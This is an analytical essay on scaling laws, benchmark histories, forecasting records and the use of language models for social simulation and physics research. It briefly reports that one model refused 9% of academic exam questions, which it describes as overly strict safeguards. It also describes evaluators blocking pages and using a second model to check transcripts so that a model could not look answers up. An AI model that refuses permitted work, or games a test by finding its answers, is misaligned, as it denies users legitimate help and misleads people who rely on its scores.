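P(C) = P_start + (P_max − P_start)/(1 + (C_half/C)^s)

P is the success rate after reinforcement learning with compute C. It starts at P_start and approaches a ceiling, P_max, as compute increases. C_half is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and s is the steepness of the curve. With s = 1, the model makes 91% of the possible gain at ten times C_half and 99% at a hundred times, so the last tenfold increase adds only about 8% of the possible gain.

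The group fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run using their best method, then continued the run to 100,000. The later results followed the forecast closely. The ceiling for that method was a success rate of about 61% on the held-out problems, and more compute would not have raised it much with the same model and problems.

Changing the method could raise the ceiling, though. Calculating the model's final outputs with greater numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, but many techniques that practitioners had believed to improve final performance mostly helped the model reach its ceiling sooner. Some methods that performed best with little compute fell behind when given more. A flattening curve is therefore good evidence that a particular method is near its limit, but we can infer little from it about the next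 method.

A later test suggests that forecasts are reliable only for modest increases in compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the plateau usually appears only at budgets far beyond most training runs, and that before then a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the S-shaped curve. Both gave reliable forecasts in mathematics up to about twice the compute used to fit them. Forecasts for coding and planning varied more. Doubling compute is a small increase compared with the one between OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and its predecessor, o1. According to Khatri and colleagues, o3 used over ten times as much reinforcement learning compute.

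Developers could also scale up reinforcement learning at first with unusually little extra compute. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. Ten times as much would have raised total compute by only about a third. Once a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Some of the rapid progress since 2024 probably came from the early increases, which developers can't repeat with the same method.

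### More computation per answer

Test-time compute can go into longer reasoning or repeated attempts. Repeated attempts are easier to analyse. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, so pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt.

If a model solves a problem on 10% of independent attempts, twenty attempts give it an 88% chance of at least one success. If it succeeds on only 0.1% of attempts, twenty give it a 2% chance. When a set of problems contains both kinds, extra attempts soon solve the easier ones, and the very hard ones make up more and more of what is left. This explains why average performance over mathematics and coding problems improves along a power law, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes, even though the chance of failing every attempt at any single problem shrinks exponentially, which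 is faster.

Training and test-time compute also reinforce each other. On a set of programming problems, Krajewski and colleagues found that models trained with more compute gained more from each extra attempt. A company that can afford better training therefore also gets more from the money it spends on generating answers.

Someone still has to find the correct attempt among the k. The automatic checks that make reinforcement learning work for code and proofs can do this, but a historian with twenty transcriptions of the same letter has none. Taking the most common reading helps if the errors are scattered, but if the model misreads an unusual old letterform the same way every time, the most common reading will be wrong. For such work, pass@1 is a better guide than pass@100 to what a researcher will get.

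### Do small exponents put reliability out of reach?

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, draw a pessimistic conclusion from the same exponents. Both work in computer simulation, where researchers routinely ask how much extra computation a given reduction in error will cost. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A language model's loss is comparable to the error of a numerical simulation.
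2. The loss falls as a power of the resources, with an exponent of about 0.1 at best and 0.05 for compute.
3. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes 10^(1/0.1), or ten billion, times the resources, and 10²⁰ times the compute.
4. Scientific work needs errors far lower than those of current models.
5. Reasoning models and agents contain the same kind of language model, so they probably won't escape the problem.

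They conclude that scaling can't feasibly make these models reliable enough for science. For comparison, Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a result from random samples, has an exponent of 1/2, so cutting its error tenfold takes a hundred times the computation. People who run these simulations already consider that a heavy demand.

The arithmetic is right, but the weakest premise is the comparison between loss and error. Coveney and Succi call loss a "pseudo-metric" and grant that slightly mispredicting the next word often does no harm. They expect the difference between loss and error to vanish when models do quantitative work, but they don't show that it does. In the table above, errors on the task fell more than 70-fold while the loss fell by less than half. A tenfold cut in total loss isn't a sensible goal anyway, because the unpredictability of text sets a floor far above that level,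 even for a perfect model of English.

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, answer that the floor makes things worse, because the closer the loss gets to it, the less each increase in resources lowers the total, so the effective exponent shrinks. They are right about the total, as the fall of less than 3% for Chinchilla shows. But the floor consists of choices that writers could have made differently, and a model that can't guess them isn't making mistakes that matter to a scientist. Leaving out the floor also distorts the estimated exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that doing so changed the fitted exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two in six models from the Pythia series.

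Part of the objection still holds. The corrected Hoffmann formula implies that cutting Chinchilla's shortfall tenfold would take about 400,000 times its compute and around 900 trillion training tokens, three times Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock of human-written text. A researcher can expect slow progress on a task that improves only through better prediction of ordinary text and lies on a flat part of the S-shaped curve.

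Succi and colleagues also offer a reason why the exponents are small. They borrow a theory from earlier work in which the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the data. For language they take d to be around 100, which gives 0.04. If that is right, better engineering won't produce a steep curve from the same data. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reaches a similar position by another route. It hypothesizes that changes to architecture and data alter the coefficients of a scaling law but not its exponents.

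This weakens the common reply that better training methods will bring better exponents. Better methods still matter, because on a flat curve even a small improvement in the coefficients is worth a lot of compute. Near Chinchilla's scale, a method that lowered the shortfall by 10% would help as much as using about 1.8 times the compute. The exponents also describe only pretraining. Reinforcement learning follows a different curve, in success rates instead of loss. Coveney and Succi cite GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI built mainly by scaling up pretraining, as a sign of diminishing returns, since it improved on writing and empathy but hardly at all on mathematics and science. This is fair evidence about pretraining but little evidence about scaling as a whole, because reasoning models were already better at mathematics and science.

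Another problem with the premise about reasoning models and agents is that a system can make far fewer errors than the language model inside it. Suppose a model gets 600 out of 1,000 answers right, and a checking program accepts all the right answers and rejects 99% of the wrong ones. The program accepts 604 answers, of which 4 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 40% to 0.7% without retraining the model. Coveney and Succi come close to conceding this when they suggest letting the language model propose steps while other components evaluate them. But the gain depends on how reliably the checker rejects wrong answers. If it accepts 30% of them, as a second language model that makes similar mistakes might, 17% of the accepted answers are still wrong.

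*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes a separate theoretical argument that doesn't rely on small exponents. It argues that each task has its own maximum reliability, which no model can exceed, whatever its size or design. Some such limit must exist wherever the input doesn't settle the answer. For example, if damp has destroyed half a word in a letter and two readings fit what remains, a larger model can't recover the word from the image, though a second copy of the letter might show which reading is right.

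## How past predictions about model limits turned out

Many people who expect the remaining gaps to close base that view on past progress rather than on scaling laws. They have watched models fail at something one year and do it easily the next, sometimes after an expert had explained why models couldn't do it, and they expect today's failures to go the same way. This inductive argument holds only if the past gaps really closed and resemble the gaps that researchers face now.

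### Two tests built to be hard

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields. They tested candidate questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. In January 2025, the best model got 8% of the full set right. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2.

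The 8% came from a model working without tools, while Fable 5.2 had them. hugobowne, in *Humanity’s Last Exam*, describes how Anthropic ran the exam with tools for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The model could search the web, open pages and run code. To stop it from looking up answers, Anthropic blocked pages known to discuss the exam, had another model read the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on such a page. In June, R&D World (2026) put together scores with and without tools, which make up the middle rows here:

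| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Best model of January 2025 | 8% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | – | 74.2% |

Tools added 5.5 to 10.8 points, so they explain only a small part of the rise. Users may see weaker performance than the headline score suggests. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 53% in an independent test in which it refused 9% of the questions.

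Scores on FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems, rose even further. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. When Epoch AI introduced the test in November 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the best score at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. That month, GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in Tier 4, the hardest group, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. AI systems have therefore solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, but this doesn't show that any one model can solve them all every time.

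Part of the early gap came from errors in the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Models had probably lost points for right answers because of some of those errors, so the rise from 40% to 94% reflects both better models and a better answer key. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Neither the errors nor OpenAI's involvement is likely to explain a rise this large, but both make the exact numbers less trustworthy.

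Test conditions can affect scores as much as a new generation of models does. A comment in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each contained two FrontierMath scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. More recently, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, with OpenAI's own harness (the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions) and 62.7% with a neutral one, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A researcher who uses the model through an ordinary chat window has neither harness, so their results may not match either score.

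### Who expected too little

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts about AI, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

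| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd, more bullish than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
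| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd traces the slow forecasts to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the two trends. Todd also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and the same amount of progress may later take a score from 10% to 20% rather than from 10% to 12%. If scores follow an S-shaped curve, this pattern is expected near the bottom of the curve.

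Nearly all of these misses follow from the faster trend continuing, so they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Optimists have also been wrong, over other periods. Marcus (2025) recalls Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, a review of ChatGPT's first three years. In the 1970s, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. The finding that almost everyone underestimated progress is about 2025 and 2026, and someone who had concluded from Minsky's error that forecasters overestimate progress would have predicted those years badly.

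Forecasting provides some of the best evidence that a gap has closed, because no model could have memorised the answers. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to need one or two (Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future*, 2025). In July 2026 the same institute reported that AI had probably matched them (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville withdrew a year-old judgment that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

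Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects that the superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024, while AI developers have since been given different questions, of a kind they can train for. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the matter, but the objection is reasonable. It applies less to the contest in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), in which professionals and AI forecasters compete head to head. A team of the ten best bots scored −20.03 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026, where zero means equal. The last difference is far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. These questions ask only whether an event will happen. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026)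 says nobody yet knows how well the bots' success carries over to other kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Marcus's seven predictions about GPT-4

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of scaling, published seven predictions about GPT-4 on Christmas Day 2022, less than three months before its release. In a 2025 review, he judged that almost all of them remained true for GPT-4 and every model since. His claim about GPT-4 can be scored separately from his claim that its faults persisted in later models.

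1. GPT-4 would be hard to control and make a significant number of stupid, unpredictable errors. This held for GPT-4, whose slips in Korinek's textbook derivation are a fair example. As a claim about later models it is too vague to score, because Marcus gave no number of errors that would count as few.
2. Its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would be unreliable, and it would not give reliable medical advice. The part about mathematics held for GPT-4 and has since failed badly. The part about the physical world has aged better, since models still make elementary mistakes about what is in a picture. The medical part lacks a standard of reliability to score it by.
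3. Hallucinations (fluent but false statements) would be common and easy to provoke, and safeguards would be too weak in some places and too strict in others. All of this held for GPT-4. Safeguards are still too strict in places, as Fable 5's refusals on an academic exam suggest.
4. Developers would not be able to connect its output reliably to other programs. This was roughly right in March 2023 and failed soon afterwards. OpenAI added a way for its models to call other programs that June, and in 2024 a mode that forces output into a format the developer specifies. FrontierMath now requires each answer as a working Python function, so a model that couldn't do this would score zero.
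5. GPT-4 would not be a general intelligence. Without outside help it would not beat Meta's specialised program at the board game Diplomacy, drive a car reliably, or run a versatile household robot. This held, and it is the best of the seven as a prediction because it names tasks. The robot part still holds. Fable 5.2 can make a robot unscrew a bottle cap, but that is a long way from housework.
6. Alignment would remain unsolved, and people would find hidden bias within months. This held and still does. Anthropic gave alignment as one reason for delaying its next model.
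7. Scaling alone would help only up to a point, and trustworthy general intelligence would come from more structured systems with built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning. Nobody can score the second half until such a system exists. The first half depends on what counts as scaling. Marcus treats models' use of calculators and Python as support for the prediction, while someone who counts reinforcement learning and test-time compute as scale would say that scaling did most of the work.

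Marcus was mostly right about GPT-4 but much less right about which limits would last. His predictions that still hold are mainly ones that a single bad answer can support. "It will still make stupid errors", for example, is false only of a model that makes almost none. Likewise, a single remaining gap would make "every gap will close" false. Marcus did worse when he was specific about later progress. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast the kind of progress in mathematics that arrived in 2026, and Todd reports that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

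### Lines drawn in advance

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, was once sceptical of language models but has at least partly changed position. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) looks back on talks from 2018 to 2021 that treated the models as toys. Around 2021, Carlini thought that training on next-word prediction could not produce text that was coherent for more than a few paragraphs, or give a model any internal picture of the world. Models later exceeded every limit that Carlini might have set.

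Carlini and Marcus disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Marcus compares deep learning to a better ladder, which doesn't necessarily get you to the moon. Carlini had considered a similar comparison, with towers and balloons, but rejected it. Physics explains why those can't reach the moon, whereas no known law sets a comparable limit for language models. Critics have instead proposed a series of limits and moved each one after a model passed it.

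I think it would be a mistake to read this as a case for confidence in progress.

Carlini still expected a fundamental obstacle but had no idea what it would be. Carlini took seriously both the possibility that models would beat experts at most cognitive work within three to five years and the possibility of a long plateau. One of Carlini's examples of a trend that ended is the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, and astronauts reached the moon. Then the share halved, and the last landing was in 1972. Someone extrapolating in 1969 would have been wrong because funding fell, although the physics had not changed.

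Carlini advises anyone who believes in a limit to name it beforehand and to admit the mistake if a model passes it. Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist who now writes about science, did something close to this in 2026 by challenging AI companies to carry out a calculation in a simplified theory of particle physics. Von Hippel chose the calculation because it seemed to need an impractical amount of computation and not just a clever idea. Claude completed it about a month later (von Hippel, 2026, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*). A challenge set in advance is better evidence than a gap that someone recalls after it has closed. Anthropic published the account and would have had less reason to publish a failure, but von Hippel also has a blog and could have reported a failure there.

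### How fast models are improving now

Progress at Anthropic has sped up further. METR (2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, used internal data to estimate that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mainly because AI helps with the research. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

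*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind credited an unusually good score by its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and more investment in the organisation. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) later covered an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

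The two DeepMind statements point in different directions, but they don't strictly contradict each other, because AI could contribute a lot to a steady rate of progress if progress would otherwise have slowed. The October report included numbers to support its claim. The labs may also differ from one another. None of this supports planning for a slowdown, but METR's doubling covers only one company and tasks that are clearly specified, which many research tasks are not.

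### Which gaps get into the record

Benchmarks make it look as if gaps close more often than they do. Phan and colleagues kept questions that the models of the day got wrong, so scores could hardly fall. Even a new model that was no better overall would have got some of them right, because it would have had different weak spots. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers train for the skills it covers and advertise the results. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that the two new models led on 13 of the 15 score lines in Anthropic's launch comparison. Anthropic chose the tests, and on one of the coding tests Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Google's model.

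When models do well on a test, evaluators move on to a harder one. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists Humanity's Last Exam among its legacy tests and uses a refined version, HLE-Diamond. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a set of 68 mathematics problems that were still open in August 2026. This is sensible, but it produces a long list of retired tests, nearly all of which models have beaten, while nobody keeps a similar list of the complaints from 2023 that users still have.

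Suppose, using invented numbers, that people named 100 gaps in 2023 and that 50 of them had a benchmark. Since then, 45 of the 50 with a benchmark have closed, but only 15 of the other 50 have. Someone who looks only at benchmark histories will conclude that 90% of gaps close, when the true figure is 60% overall and 30% for gaps without a benchmark.

A high score can also hide failures on the very skill that the test covers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes this case in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. A person who can do advanced mathematics can almost certainly do sums, so one exam tells us a lot about that person. Language models don't follow this pattern. Mitchell gives several ways in which a score can mislead:

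- The model may have seen the questions. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones.
- It may depend on the wording. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems, such as that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average, and the models they tested did substantially worse.
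- It may be right for the wrong reason. A network that classified skin lesions accurately was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, because doctors' pictures of malignant lesions often included one.

These examples involve older systems, so we can't use them to estimate how often current models fail in the same ways. But the general point still holds. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found that the five best models got 96% to 98% of easy questions right on one try, but averaged only 86% when they had to answer correctly on every try and every variant.

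The bias that matters most to researchers is towards tasks whose answers a program can check. These tasks are easy to turn into benchmarks, and reinforcement learning works best on them, so the best-documented gaps are the ones developers were best able to close. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) had thirty experts grade AI solutions to ten research problems in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly, two more than OpenAI's model in the previous round, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. The best system got nine right, yet a third of its answers received negative average scores in a category where exposition was generally weak. Citations had improved a good deal since the previous round, so this gap is narrowing too, though later than the gap in correctness.

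The same split appears within a single test of office work. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 met the written requirements more often than the cheaper Opus 5.5, but that Opus scored slightly higher, 1,800 points to 1,785, when judges compared the finished work. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of comparisons, which is practically a tie. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, noticed that Opus kept its edge where a judge assesses the result, and still prefers Opus for editing.

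Todd's evidence is less prone to selective memory than a list of beaten benchmarks, because the forecasters made their predictions before they knew the outcome. It is still biased towards checkable tasks, since a forecasting panel needs questions with clear answers. The induction is therefore strong for an applied mathematician who wants a proof or an economist who wants working code, but much weaker for a historian who wants a perceptive reading of a letter. More benchmark results wouldn't strengthen it for the historian. A researcher could build a better record by writing down twenty tasks in the project that the current model fails, then rerunning all of them when the next model arrives, including those where nobody expects a different result.

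## Whether scale helps on research tasks

Most of the gaps recorded as closed involve mathematics, programming or forecasting, which developers care about and can score. Social simulation is a harder test of scale because developers don't usually train for it. In a social simulation, a language model stands in for the people who would answer a survey or take part in an experiment. A sociologist might use one to try out a questionnaire before paying real respondents. A good simulation has to match how often people would give each answer, not just pick the most common one. If 60% of young women in rural Thailand would agree with a statement, the model should give "agree" a probability of 60%.

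### Simulated respondents

Ziems and colleagues tested whether scale brings models closer to real people, using three sets of data:

- **The World Values Survey** covers people's beliefs and values around the world. The models predicted how a group's answers would divide, given its country, sex, age, education, class, religiosity and whether it was rural or urban. The test covered 17 countries and territories.
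- **Psych-101** is a collection of transcribed psychology experiments. The models predicted each participant's next choice from earlier choices and rewards. In almost half of the experiments, participants chose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, like gamblers trying several slot machines.
- **Americans' Changing Lives** is a study that has followed the same people since 1986. The models saw a person's earlier answers and predicted one from 2019.

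The group ran the main test on 85 existing models from an earlier project. All had the same design and were trained on the same source of web text. They had between 0.2 and 12 billion parameters and had used 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations of training compute. The group then fitted a scaling law to the losses of the best model at each level of compute.

Loss fell steadily on all three tasks. The r² of the fit was 0.97 for Psych-101, 0.88 for Americans' Changing Lives and 0.85 for the World Values Survey. An r² of 0.97 means the fitted line accounts for 97% of the variation in loss between models, so it measures how regular the improvement is. A loss that fell by only 1% with each tenfold increase in compute could still lie exactly on a line, so a high r² doesn't show that the improvement is fast. It also doesn't show whether the best model is good enough to use.

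The group tested 35 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. They compared each model's simulations with its general ability, which they summarised in one score from tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

Scale looks most promising for experiments where each option's payoff is stable and independent of the others. In one of these, the best model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, predicted 72% of choices, and the group estimates that about 40 times as much compute would raise this to 90%. Alibaba trained the model on up to 18 trillion tokens, which took roughly 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Forty times that is about an eighth of what xAI used for Grok 4, so some developers already have enough compute. But the forecast applies to models that have only been pretrained, and developers rarely release their largest models in that form.

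Models improve much more slowly at predicting people's later answers. The best model got 65% right on Americans' Changing Lives, and gaining five more percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much compute. That is somewhat more compute than was used in the largest training run known to Epoch AI. The same fitted line gives an accuracy of only 77% at a loss of zero. No model will reach a loss of zero, because people's answers in 2019 depended partly on things that had happened to them since the previous interview.

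For the World Values Survey, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the share of real people who gave each answer and q is the model's probability for it. The divergence is zero when p and q match for every answer. The lowest average divergence was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar. For comparison, if people are evenly split on a yes-or-no question, a model that predicts 80% "yes" has a divergence of 0.22 and one that predicts 90% has a divergence of 0.51, and errors of this size would ruin most surveys.

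Ziems and colleagues estimate that the divergence for Myanmar could approach zero with as little as 83 times the compute. This is too optimistic because they assumed the divergence would keep falling by 0.25 with every tenfold increase in compute until it reached zero, whereas the power law in their own method flattens out. If 0.25 is the exponent of that law, 83 times the compute would reduce the divergence to about 0.16. The survey data also limit how low the divergence can go, because they include questions with as few as 30 answers from a given population group. With 30 respondents and four possible answers, chance alone puts a survey about 0.05 away from the population it represents.

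### Populations and experiments that gain less

General ability predicted simulation quality well for some countries and barely at all for others. It accounted for 60% of the differences between models in simulating Canadians, but only 8% for people in Myanmar and 6% for Pakistanis. The group suspected that the training text was responsible, so they counted how often the names of each country's ten largest cities appeared in a sample of a billion tokens of web text. Simulation quality followed general ability more closely for countries whose cities appeared more often (a rank correlation of 0.8). This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just 17 countries and the measure of coverage was rough.

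Among the 85 models that had learned from the same web text, the loss for Myanmar fell regularly with compute. But general ability was not a useful guide to the loss for Myanmar among the 35 open-weight models, whose developers had used different data and methods. One likely reason is that developers raise general scores partly by adding to the training data mathematics problems, code and synthetic textbooks, none of which contain much about opinions in Myanmar. A researcher who studies a poorly covered population therefore can't infer much from a new model's launch scores.

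For at least a third of the psychology experiments, the group doesn't expect scale alone to help. In one of them, the options' payoffs were linked, so participants could use what they learned about one option to estimate another's value. More compute did not improve predictions of their choices. In seven other experiments, loss and accuracy were only loosely related, so a lower loss gave little reason to expect better predictions. These included studies of risk aversion, of how people forget one task while learning another, and of what they do when two similar tasks need different strategies. Part of the difficulty may be that people are inconsistent. Someone's willingness to take risks can change from one session to the next, in which case there is no stable pattern for a larger model to learn.

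Ziems and colleagues tested whether the models might have had the ability but the prompts failed to bring it out. They fine-tuned seven models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, training each one further on the task itself with 16 million tokens from Psych-101. They then compared small and large models on the five experiments where scale had helped least and on two where it had helped a lot.

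Size made a significant difference in both experiments where scale had already helped, and in one weak case, a gambling task in which people differed in how much they valued later rewards. So the earlier failure on that task probably came from a mismatch between its participants and the people described in web text. On the other four weak tasks, the largest models had no significant advantage over the smallest. A shortage of examples can't easily explain this, since the same training data were enough for the two strong tasks. But 8 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the group attributes one of the four results to noise. The test is good evidence that the obvious remedies don't work on small models, though it doesn't rule out that a future model will predict risky choices well.

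### Why simulated people agree too much

Ziems and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that even the best models understate how much people's opinions vary, and that post-training makes this worse. They therefore tested only pretrained models.

The likely cause is a difference in what the two kinds of training reward. In pretraining, a model minimises its loss by matching the frequencies in the text. If 60% of writers continue a sentence one way and 40% another, the best prediction is 60/40. Reinforcement learning instead favours whichever answer gets the higher reward. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, and the best probabilities under that rule are

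q(y) ∝ p(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Here p(y) is the pretrained model's probability for answer y, r(y) is the reward for that answer, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the pretrained model gives "agree" 60% and "disagree" 40%, raters' preferences make the reward for "agree" higher by 0.2, and β is 0.1. The odds of "agree" rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e² ≈ 11, or a probability of about 92%. A slight preference for "agree" is therefore enough to cut "disagree" from 40% to about 8%, even if the raters don't dislike it.

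A researcher who simulated 1,000 people with this model would count about 920 who agree instead of 600. Simulating 10,000 would only narrow the margin of error around the same wrong figure. The error matters most in research about variation itself, such as a study of political polarisation or of dissent within a religious group. A new model could also be better at mathematics but worse at reproducing this variation, if its developer has used more reinforcement learning. Researchers could instead ask the model what share of a group would agree, which makes the spread of opinion a factual question, but they would still need to check the estimates against real respondents.

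This limits how far the results from small pretrained models carry over to the systems researchers use. Grok 4 used about five million times the compute of the largest models in the controlled test. The 35 open-weight models are closer to Grok 4 in compute but still fall short of it, and Ziems and colleagues advise treating their extrapolations as rough magnitudes. They also tested only multiple-choice answers, so the results don't cover simulated interviews or groups of simulated people who talk to each other. Neither set of models could search the web or reason at length before answering. The study is most useful for judging which populations and behaviours a model can learn about from web text, and is a poor guide to how well ChatGPT will simulate, for example, a Pakistani farmer.

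The group recommends that researchers who study well-covered populations start investing in simulation for uses such as pilot studies. This is sensible because the real survey that follows a pilot will expose the errors. The group also predicts that simulating people in places such as Canada and China will become more reliable than surveying them. Their evidence doesn't support this, because they scored every simulation against an existing survey, and opinions can change after a model's training text ends.

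### Physics problems with one right answer

Scale and post-training together have helped much more with calculations. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A world expert in the right specialty could typically solve one in about a day or less without AI, while experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer. Each problem had an answer, usually a number, that a program could check and that was hard to guess. The group asked for the hardest problems that met these conditions and did not remove problems that AI could solve, so the collection is closer to normal work than a benchmark filtered to defeat current models.

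Five agents tried every problem once with web search and once without. None received hints.

| Agent | Solved with search | Solved without search | Cost of all 50 with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 |

GPT-6 Astra failed only one of the 50 problems, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. No other agent solved it either. The model initially seemed to have missed several others, but when the specialists rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions and the model had been right. With a single attempt at 50 problems, a score of 98% is compatible with a true success rate of about 90%, so the three-problem lead over Opus may be luck. The lead over the cheaper models is too large to be explained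 that way.

Many of the problems were variations on published calculations. One required the four-dimensional version of a result from a paper about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime. Solving it meant finding the paper, adapting its equations and writing a program that could handle points where the equations break down. Gemini and GLM found the paper but used some of its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, an error that an expert would probably have noticed.

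Search made little difference on average, even though many of the problems depended on formulas that weren't in the prompt. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. That fits the survey results. Physicists publish most of their formulas in papers that developers can train on, but few people in Myanmar have written about their opinions in English.

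Chandra and colleagues describe these as "turn-the-crank" problems, where known techniques extend a known result. They advised contributors to publish anything important instead of submitting it. In their experience, agents are still poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a related, easier problem when the original is too hard. They did not measure this, but another physics benchmark tests more of the research process.

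*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 56 tasks, each based on one of its contributors' own research projects. An agent gets a brief like one a lab head might give a new member, and has to review the literature, plan and carry out the work, and write a paper. To pass, it must get the numbers right and meet every requirement that the physicist who wrote the task considers essential. Each of the 22 models tried every task three times, making 168 attempts per model. No model passed on more than 46 of them (27%).

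GPT-6 Astra was one of those models, so it got 98% on the calculations and at most 27% on the projects. Some of that difference comes from the scoring. An agent that met each of ten independent requirements 88% of the time would pass only 28% of the tasks. But physicists who read all of Astra's attempts found that its main weaknesses were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and limited expert intuition. Gaps in its knowledge of physics and errors in execution mattered less.

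### Research with no fixed answer

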